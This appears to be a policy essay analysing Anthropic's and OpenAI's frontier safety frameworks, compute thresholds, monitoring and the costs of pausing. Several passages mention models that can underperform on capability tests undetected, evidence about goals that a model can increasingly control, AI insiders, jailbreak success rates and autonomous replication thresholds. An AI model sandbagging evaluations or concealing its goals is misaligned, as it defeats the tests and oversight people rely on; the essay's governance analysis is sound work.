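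Filters can also fail unnoticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models without the filters against biological weapons, while the company wrongly believed that this safeguard, one of its most important, was running. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have caught. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges during that time. A later review of stored conversations found no worrying misuse.

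### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, gives both the company's own plans for automated research and its recommendations for the industry. The table compares the two and adds progress from the roadmap as of October 19, 2026.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Progress |
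|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by states | Complete ambitious research projects on security | A strong argument that theft will not help even top-tier states cause a catastrophe; probably SL4 | Prototypes built; broader hardening due July 1, 2027 |
| Insiders, human or AI | Keep full records of critical AI development and use AI to search them | Even insiders with the most access cannot do significantly more harm | Due January 1, 2027 |
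| Dangerous goals | Assess each model's behavior, partly by studying its internal workings | A strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself | Assessments in use; the separate roadmap goal retired |
| Misuse through products | Find weaknesses better than paid outside testers do | Even well-resourced groups cannot reliably get past the safeguards | Goal met on October 6 |

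Anthropic mostly plans activities rather than the recommended results. It could complete a planned research project on security, find that the method is impractical, and still not meet the recommendation. This is a fair way to plan research with an uncertain outcome, but it means that progress on the roadmap doesn't measure how close the company is to the safeguards it considers necessary.

The clearest success is in preventing misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February the company was only moderately confident that it could build an internal method that matched its outside testers. Its automated system then beat the best human attempt on 23 of 24 combinations of question and filter and equalled it on the other. The system took one to two days, while people took weeks or months. The comparison covered only filters against biological weapons, and the goal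 was to find weaknesses, not to fix them.

In May, Anthropic also postponed the first phase of its security research by more than four months so staff could work on basic hardening. In October it retired its alignment goal because an extra check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and because it wanted to reconsider which goals work best. It had also tested its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended. Both decisions may be right, but they leave Anthropic with no dated goal for the safeguard that depends most on unsolved research, apart from keeping a public document about Claude's intended character up to date.

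The timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic thought it plausible that its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. Zinner reports that it declared the threshold met on November 10, 2026. Full records of AI development were not due for another 52 days, and the broader hardening for another 233. Anthropic based the declaration partly on future models, so it may have had some of that time before the safeguards were needed. But it can miss the roadmap's dates without having to stop anything.

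### OpenAI's test of its top level

OpenAI's cybersecurity case is the best available test of a top-tier trigger. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough for a Critical model. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees this process.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Disclosed the Hugging Face break-in |
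| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in training, a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and plans to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

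OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra. The large run that OpenAI held back for longer was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI has not said when that hold began, but it lasted at least from August 18 to August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

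The Critical finding itself stopped less work, because OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to slow Astra's development, whereas the framework calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it specified the first safeguards on the day of the announcement, so a complete halt was no longer required. That reading is defensible, but it makes the requirement very easy to satisfy, since a company can list safeguards in a day and may need months to put them into effect. On August 18, a significant number of research workloads had still not moved to the new environments.

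OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. It isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. For the release, it trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI also has further filters behind those refusals.

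In its posts about Astra, OpenAI did not claim that it had reached SL4 or SL5, or that its controls could keep out a leading state. It judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and its own leadership made the final decision. The release came 27 days after the first announcement.

Mowshowitz credits both companies with what look like good decisions about which models to release. But he expects a developer to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He argues that companies should honor thresholds even then, and should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule while a decision under it is pending. Eleven days after the Astra finding, while the model was still awaiting release, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. To its credit, it still applied the old threshold and declared Astra had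 met it.

### Ready safeguards and a search for them

A trigger can switch on existing safeguards or start a search for suitable ones. For weapons, Anthropic's older policy described the protections in advance, and the company credits the policy with pushing staff to build them in time. OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards at its Critical level but largely left the company to decide what those were after finding that a model had reached that level.

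The search was quick because much of the work was already under way. OpenAI had released its first model with High cyber capability in February, strengthened its protections with each later model, and been monitoring some internal agents. A developer that starts looking for SL5 when its trigger goes off would have no comparable head start.

The table shows how much horizons would grow during such delays if a model had a 16-hour horizon at the trigger and development continued, with horizons doubling every 105 days as in the earlier illustration. Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a period of up to two years, so the two-year case may be optimistic.

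| Time from trigger to working safeguards | Example | Horizon when the safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 27 days | OpenAI's first announcement about Astra to its release | 19 hours |
| Six months | SL5, if the developer has already prepared for it | 54 hours |
| Two years | Isolated networks built from the start | About 2,000 hours, or a working year |

If the safeguards take four weeks to prepare, the model will be only slightly more capable when they are ready, but if they take two years, it will be far more capable than the one that set off the trigger, unless the developer has stopped in the meantime. The developer can therefore wait for the final trigger before starting a short search for better filters or isolation, but has to prepare protection against state attackers long before then.

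A late search also gives the people who define "adequate" a reason to set the standard at the controls they know they can finish soon, because a valuable model is waiting. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this. But it had not published a detailed standard for a Critical model beforehand, so outsiders cannot compare the safeguards it built with those it would have required before Astra existed.

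Halting is the one safeguard that needs little technology, and both companies have shown that they can do it. Anthropic has taken two such steps, though no capability threshold required them. Earlier in the year, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. In August, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents.

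A developer can write similar exit criteria for security because it can check whether a network is isolated or whether two people must approve access to the weights. Criteria for a model's goals are much harder to write as long as the evidence depends on reasoning that the model can increasingly control. A developer that promised to halt until it had strong evidence about those goals could not say how long the halt would last.

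## Using computing power in place of capability tests

When tests of research ability stop working, a developer or regulator can use training compute instead, which is easier to measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the main case for using it. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the figure before a run begins. A business that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its training data. It is also hard for developers to reduce the figure without making the model weaker, whereas they can make a model look less capable by choosing which tests to use.

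Astra could underperform on tests undetected when instructed to, which casts doubt on any low test score. Training compute avoids this problem because nothing a model does during a test changes how many operations went into training it.

Compute therefore reliably measures the size of a training run, but its link to research ability is much looser and has weakened since 2024.

### Counting the operations

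The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

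For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider can work out a similar figure from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At an average of 40% of full speed, 20,000 of these chips would take about 24 weeks to train this model. A cloud company that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can check whether the customer's figure is plausible.

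Most outsiders don't know how much computing power AI companies use. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it could not establish whether a larger training run explained the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to see how companies allocate their computing power. It describes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

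There is also disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because later fine-tuning usually needed about 1% as much compute. That advice is now outdated, because the large run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was for reinforcement learning, and a rule limited to pre-training would not have covered it.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

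The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this threshold as still in force in September 2026.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the order was rescinded on January 20, 2025. The rescission ended the reporting requirement. Later that year, California used the same threshold in its law SB 53, which also counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still refers to SB 53 as a law with its own requirements.

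Under these rules, compute determines which developers must provide information and take precautions, but no one has to stop at a given amount of compute. The rules also cover more models each year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that covers so many models does little to identify the few that might automate AI research.

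Anthropic used compute to decide when to test. Under its 2023 policy, it applied its fourfold retesting rule even during a training run and aimed to set its warning level a factor of six below the level that worried it. A model just below the warning level at one test could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still leave a margin of 6/4, or 1.5. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, the company would have had about 67 days to finish its tests before continued training used up that margin, or 34 days at double the pace.

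The arithmetic works only if a developer can tell how far the warning level is from the danger, which is why Anthropic dropped the margin in its October 2024 revision. It also lengthened the interval between checks for improvements made after pre-training from three months to six, because frequent testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on these changes, accepts six months for now but warns against relying on it once progress speeds up. Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements were worth a factor of three a year, or about 1.7 in six months. If they came three times as fast, six months would bring a factor of 5.2, almost all of the old margin. Anthropic's current policy has no compute-based rule for retesting.

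Other proposals would use compute to stop development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training runs above a set compute limit. Governments would enforce it through restrictions built into chips, registers of who owns them, and export controls. The paper favors compute over tests of dangerous abilities because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of.

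It mentions possible limits of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a group of connected chips. Running at 40% of full speed, a group at the hardware limit would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in a month. A limit on hardware speed therefore does little to restrict the total computation in a run unless someone also monitors how long the run lasts.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. To verify a pause, rival companies and governments need something they can check, and compute is an obvious candidate.

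### A filter needs a second test

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She expected that fixed thresholds would not reduce risk.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to increase risk, but each link is imperfect. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

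Heim and Koessler mainly disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for. They want an easy-to-apply first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs. The two would also allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as developers can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

This is a sensible use of a crude measure, but it requires a better measure for the second stage. Above the last measurable threshold, tests can no longer show that the safeguards are unnecessary, so a developer that applied them because of a compute figure might never have the evidence to remove them. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds therefore gives little support to using compute alone as the final trigger.

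They also expected the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually. They cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, and doubted that such improvements would let it catch up with a model trained on orders of magnitude more compute. Later developments have made these expectations harder to rely on.

Reinforcement learning is one reason computing power may be an unreliable substitute for capability tests. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes how a small amount of extra training can teach a model to reason at greater length, with large gains in performance. Reinforcement learning also requires less communication between chips than pre-training, so a developer can more easily spread a run across several sites, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

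Developers can also use more compute when a model is running (inference). In a hypothetical example from Ansari, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. But even a tenfold gain would let a model just above the EU threshold match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

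One possible fix is to combine training and inference compute into a single measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it calls imperfect. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute would get the same score. However, the right weights probably differ between tasks, and a developer cannot know the inference figure until it decides how to use the model. The combined measure would therefore no longer be fixed before training, which was one of the main advantages of using compute.

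Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, causes a different problem. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) notes that it can preserve performance while avoiding much of the computation that reinforcement learning requires. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student model with 8 billion parameters learned from 37 successful examples from its teacher. Of 44 unfamiliar tasks, the teacher solved 20, while the student solved 9 in one round and 11 in another.

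Even if each of the 37 examples contained 100,000 tokens, one pass through them all would take only about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than ten minutes on a single A100 at full speed. The student was already a working model, so the examples explain only part of its performance, and it succeeded only about half as often as its teacher. Still, if a rule counted the compute for each run separately, this training would add almost nothing. The EU partly avoids this problem by also counting compute used to generate synthetic training data.

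### How quickly a fixed cap goes out of date

Better algorithms would weaken a compute cap even if nobody tried to get around it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports using compute to regulate AI, predicts that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective over time.

Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the run that matches today's largest permitted model needs

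10²⁶ / gᵗ

The table gives results for several rates. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's rough estimate of $70 million in chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 2024 prices.

| Efficiency gain per year | Matching run after one year | Matching run after two years | Rental cost of the two-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | $22 million |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $7.8 million |
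| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $860,000 |
| 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | $96,000 |

The first row is the slow end of Epoch AI's 95% interval for efficiency gains, and the fast end is about 6.3 times a year. The ninefold row is close to the 8.4 times a year implied by Anthropic's 2025 estimates of a factor of 2.8 from better algorithms and another factor of 3 from improvements after pre-training. The last row is the rate that would double the overall pace of progress in Cotra's example.

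The cap also lets a developer keep improving its models at the permitted size. If computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a factor of 3 a year, freezing the size of training runs halves the pace of progress. But if AI doubles the pace at which algorithms improve, from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9 a year, progress under the cap is as fast as it was without one. If algorithms improve by a factor of 27 a year, progress is 50% faster than the original pace.

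A fixed cap on computing power therefore weakens fastest when AI speeds up AI research, which is also when capability tests are likely to fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in a test called CORE-Bench to saturating it fifteen months later. Models that can do this work make the test less useful and can also help find the better algorithms that undermine the cap.

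Halving the pace could still be very valuable. At the doubling time used earlier, a developer had about 460 days between a 16-hour time horizon and a two-month one. If horizons grow in step with effective compute, a cap that halved the pace would double that to about 920 days, enough to finish a year's work on security with plenty of time left. The cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements may be discoverable only in very large runs. A cap is much better suited to delaying dangerous abilities than to showing when they have arrived.

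A regulator could lower the cap as algorithms improve. It would have to revise the cap about every 7.6 months to keep it within a factor of two of being up to date if efficiency improved threefold a year, every 3.8 months at ninefold and every 2.5 months at 27-fold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use broad capability tests and lower the cap when a new model matches an older one with less compute.

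Measuring efficiency would be easier than testing the most capable models. The panel could measure it on smaller models, which still fail some of the tests, and use the results to estimate the gain for the most capable ones. But some algorithms help large models more than small ones, so the estimate could be wrong for the models that matter most.

A falling cap also applies to more people. Many start-ups and some universities can afford a run that costs less than $1 million. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency rises, because society may become better at handling a given level of ability. This is plausible for dangers such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use AI too. The argument is less reassuring for research automation inside an AI company, where the same ability remains just as useful for building the next model.

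### Effective compute brings the tests back

Anthropic tried to solve the efficiency problem by counting effective compute. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute is four times as high, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. To apply this definition, a company has to measure the new model's performance, so it still needs some of the capability measurement that compute was supposed to replace.

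The approach isn't entirely circular, because a model's error in predicting unseen text can keep falling after the model has passed every task in a test suite. In 2023 Anthropic gave this error as an example of what it could track. But better text prediction may not bring a matching gain in research ability, and reinforcement learning can improve a model's research ability without improving its text prediction.

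By 2025 Anthropic planned to use performance on material related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question. It applied effective compute only to pre-training, and used the six-month interval for other improvements because it had no way to measure them. It estimated total growth at 4.2 × 2.8 × 3, or about 35 times a year. The last factor, which represents improvements after pre-training, accounts for just under a third of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

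Effective compute can reveal a large advance in pre-training, even one that comes entirely from better algorithms. But it can easily miss advances from reinforcement learning, better tools or longer reasoning, which may matter more for an AI system that does research.

### Limits on experiments and research agents

A company could instead limit the computing power that goes into its research. AI agents can supply far more labor than a human staff, but they still need chips to try out their ideas. Under Cotra's assumption that labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

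√(L × E)

where L is research labor and E is compute for experiments. If AI multiplies labor by nine, a company could keep algorithms improving at the old pace by cutting experiment compute to a ninth. But if labor has a weight of 0.7 and experiments only 0.3, it would have to cut experiment compute to about 1/168. Nobody knows the weights well enough to set such a limit with confidence.

An auditor who can see how a company allocates its chips could detect a large increase in experiments, whichever model or group of people is running them. The auditor would not detect progress from theory or very small experiments. Companies could also classify an experiment as a product training run, sometimes with good reason, since large runs often serve both purposes.

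The compute used to run research agents is a more direct measure of automated labor. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could therefore write about 45 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 28,500 copies to write continuously for a year. The real number would be lower, perhaps by a large factor, because agents also have to read, but a company could still run a very large research workforce without starting a new training run.

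A sharp rise in the compute used by AI research agents would be a useful leading indicator, because it could appear before their research produced better models. But it would not show how good the agents' work was. A fixed compute limit would also go out of date as more capable models did better work with the same number of tokens, or as distillation allowed the same work to be done with less compute.

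Enforcement is another difficulty. Ansari examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and finds that fifteen already use commercial technology. But those fifteen are ready only if the organization running the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable attackers. None of the twenty is adequate against a state-level organization that runs the model itself. A developer using internal research agents both builds and runs the model, often on the same kind of chips that serve its customers. Outsiders would need records of what the agents were doing as well as how many operations they used.

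### Capping the step up from the last tested model

Finally, a developer could limit its next training run to some multiple of the compute used for the last model it could reliably test. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a weak version of this. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model had already reached a threshold and the required security was missing, Anthropic promised not to train any model with equal or greater effective compute.

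A cap set relative to a tested model has a better starting point than a round number such as 10²⁶ operations, because there is good evidence about that model. The developer can also state the cap in ordinary training compute, which is easier for outsiders to check, as long as the permitted increase shrinks over time to allow for better algorithms. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year and the total increase from compute and algorithms may be no more than fourfold, a run t years after the tested model's run may use at most 4/gᵗ times as much compute.

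| Efficiency gain per year | Permitted increase after six months | Time until the next run may be no larger than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 times | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.3 times | 7.6 months |
| 27 times | 0.8 times | 5 months |

In the last row, after six months the developer would already have to train with less compute than before. The faster AI speeds up research, the sooner this cap tightens, whereas a fixed cap becomes more permissive. The method works only if someone keeps measuring the efficiency gain. A developer that assumed a factor of 3 when the true figure was 27 would allow a total increase of about 12 times instead of four after six months.

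A cap on each increase in computing power cannot detect a sudden new ability that appears within the permitted range. It also does not stop a company from giving the old model better tools or running many more copies of it. But it limits how far a developer can move from a model it understands, which is close to what a final trigger is meant to do.

If better tests arrive, the developer can measure a newer model and restart the allowance from there. Otherwise, the allowance runs out and training runs can no longer grow. Anthropic ran out of usable tests for its lower AI research threshold in February 2026. A fourfold allowance starting then would have lasted until about May 2027 if efficiency improved threefold a year, but only until around the start of October 2026 if it improved ninefold, more than a month before Anthropic declared its highest threshold met.

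## The costs of acting early

A final trigger is meant to go off before a model is dangerous, so a developer will sometimes apply safeguards it does not need. In July 2026, Anthropic's models may already have crossed its AI research threshold, though METR later agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. A final trigger at that threshold might have forced Anthropic to apply its strongest safeguards to those models.

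### Slower research

Security would probably be the largest burden. Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing Anthropic's development, perhaps for years, or restricting its work so heavily that the effect was similar. He knows the company well, but he was arguing for dropping the requirement for such protection. No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 security slows research.

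Monitoring is much less of a burden. OpenAI's monitoring needs an extra 20% of computing. If a company monitored everything on a fixed number of chips, monitoring would therefore take a sixth of them (0.2/1.2), slightly less than the fifth of a computing cluster that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) gives.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a milder restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay later milestones. The first two columns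 of results are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm either one. They are also of little use for judging the effects of a full halt or SL5, which would slow research far more.

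### Delayed products and benefits

A delay that gives people more time to prepare for dangerous abilities also postpones useful ones. Amodei expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, but nobody has reliably estimated how much the public would lose from a month's delay.

The cost to Anthropic is slightly easier to observe. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced the 14-day wait and a delay to its next training run. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a year-long halt.

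One precaution has already inconvenienced users. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, including filters against help with biological and chemical weapons, because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. The filters sometimes blocked legitimate requests, and some customers had to ask for exemptions. Karnofsky gives no figures for either. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

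The precaution may still have been reasonable, since the evidence did not show that the risk was low either. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's filters much harder to defeat, but is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone could get past the safeguards of almost any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow a serious weapons project. He had spent only about five hours on the question and acknowledged that his estimate might be wrong.

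### Lost ground and lost safety research

How quickly a developer loses its lead depends on how much the safeguards slow it down. Suppose it is six months ahead, its rival continues at full speed, and the safeguards reduce its own pace to a fraction s of normal. Its lead then lasts

6 / (1 − s) months

A full halt uses up the lead in six months, and working at half speed uses it up in a year. If monitoring takes a sixth of the computing power and research slows in proportion, the lead lasts three years. The fear of losing the lead is therefore a serious objection to long halts and very tight security, but a weak one to monitoring.

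Anthropic also worries that a careful developer that falls behind will lose its ability to do safety research. This loss would take time to appear. During a halt, staff could still study their existing models, and might do so better with fewer product deadlines. But Karnofsky points out that some dangers may emerge only in more advanced systems. A company that had stopped would eventually have none of these to study, though there is no good estimate of how soon that would matter.

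A company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei argues that other developers copy Anthropic's practices partly because those practices attract recruits, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Amodei acknowledges that staying ahead has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

Anthropic's experience is more direct evidence that badly chosen safeguards can displace better ones. To meet its own security standard, the company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky still considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. A developer that fixes its strongest safeguards years in advance risks making the same mistake on a larger scale.

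### False alarms

Anthropic has already withdrawn one early trigger. Its first policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't automatically require the safeguards.

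Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3. The correction cost little because Anthropic had not yet activated ASL-3 for any model. If a model had reached the threshold before the correction, the company would have paid for protections it later judged unnecessary.

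But a developer may also call a trigger unnecessary because it has become inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the policies of twelve companies and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. It notes that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate changes from backsliding unless companies publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons in this case, although they rest on its own judgement of the threat.

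A false alarm that led to a public halt would probably do more damage. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone then might appear to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Karnofsky adds that a call for everyone to slow down is more credible from a company that is ahead of its rivals.

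GovAI sees more value in a pause, because it would credibly show that the company took the danger seriously and might push others to act. Neither view has been properly tested. OpenAI's pause in summer 2026 followed an actual break-in, so it doesn't show how people would react to a company that stopped because of a test result.

Burdensome consequences can also bias a company's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the upper AI research threshold could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be strong enough, but does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Using the last measurable threshold as the trigger would increase this pressure, because a single finding would require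 the most demanding safeguards.

Anthropic's later conduct gives this argument some support. Less than nine months after it removed the automatic consequences, it announced that its highest threshold had been met, although it also had legal reasons to tell investors. Lighter consequences may make a company more willing to announce that it has crossed a threshold, but they don't ensure that it shares the evidence.

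### When careful developers stop alone

Anthropic justified its 2026 rewrite mainly with a collective-action argument. The danger to society depends on every developer, so one company cannot remove it by making its own models safe. If that company pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace. The company that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

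Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had not yet arisen, and kept the sentence in July. Later that month, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, calling for coordination to slow down. These statements aren't binding, but they weaken the assumption that every serious rival would race ahead.

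In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all of them would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Karnofsky doubts that this describes the AI industry, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also exploit a rival's pause. The comparison fails only if some companies prefer an all-out race to a slowdown that binds everyone, perhaps because they hope to overtake the leaders. In that case, voluntary agreements would not be enough, and governments would have to impose the limits.

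Every developer can make the same argument. If each one loosens its safeguards because the others might, all of them can end up with weak protection that none would have chosen alone. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry in this way.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by promising to match its competitors' protection if they can show that they have contained the risk. If a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay. These promises could raise standards only if at least one rival is careful, and Anthropic worries most about the case where none is.

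Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead can still apply then, because no careless competitor would be close enough to determine the pace of development. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, so a full halt that began with a six-month lead would last less than six months. That would be enough time to improve filters or extend monitoring, but not to build SL5 security from scratch. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

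### Was the old promise binding?

Critics object that the rewrite removed the commitment that gave the policy its force. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its AI scaling outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger telling a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

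The old promise allowed exceptions. GovAI explains that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for government action.

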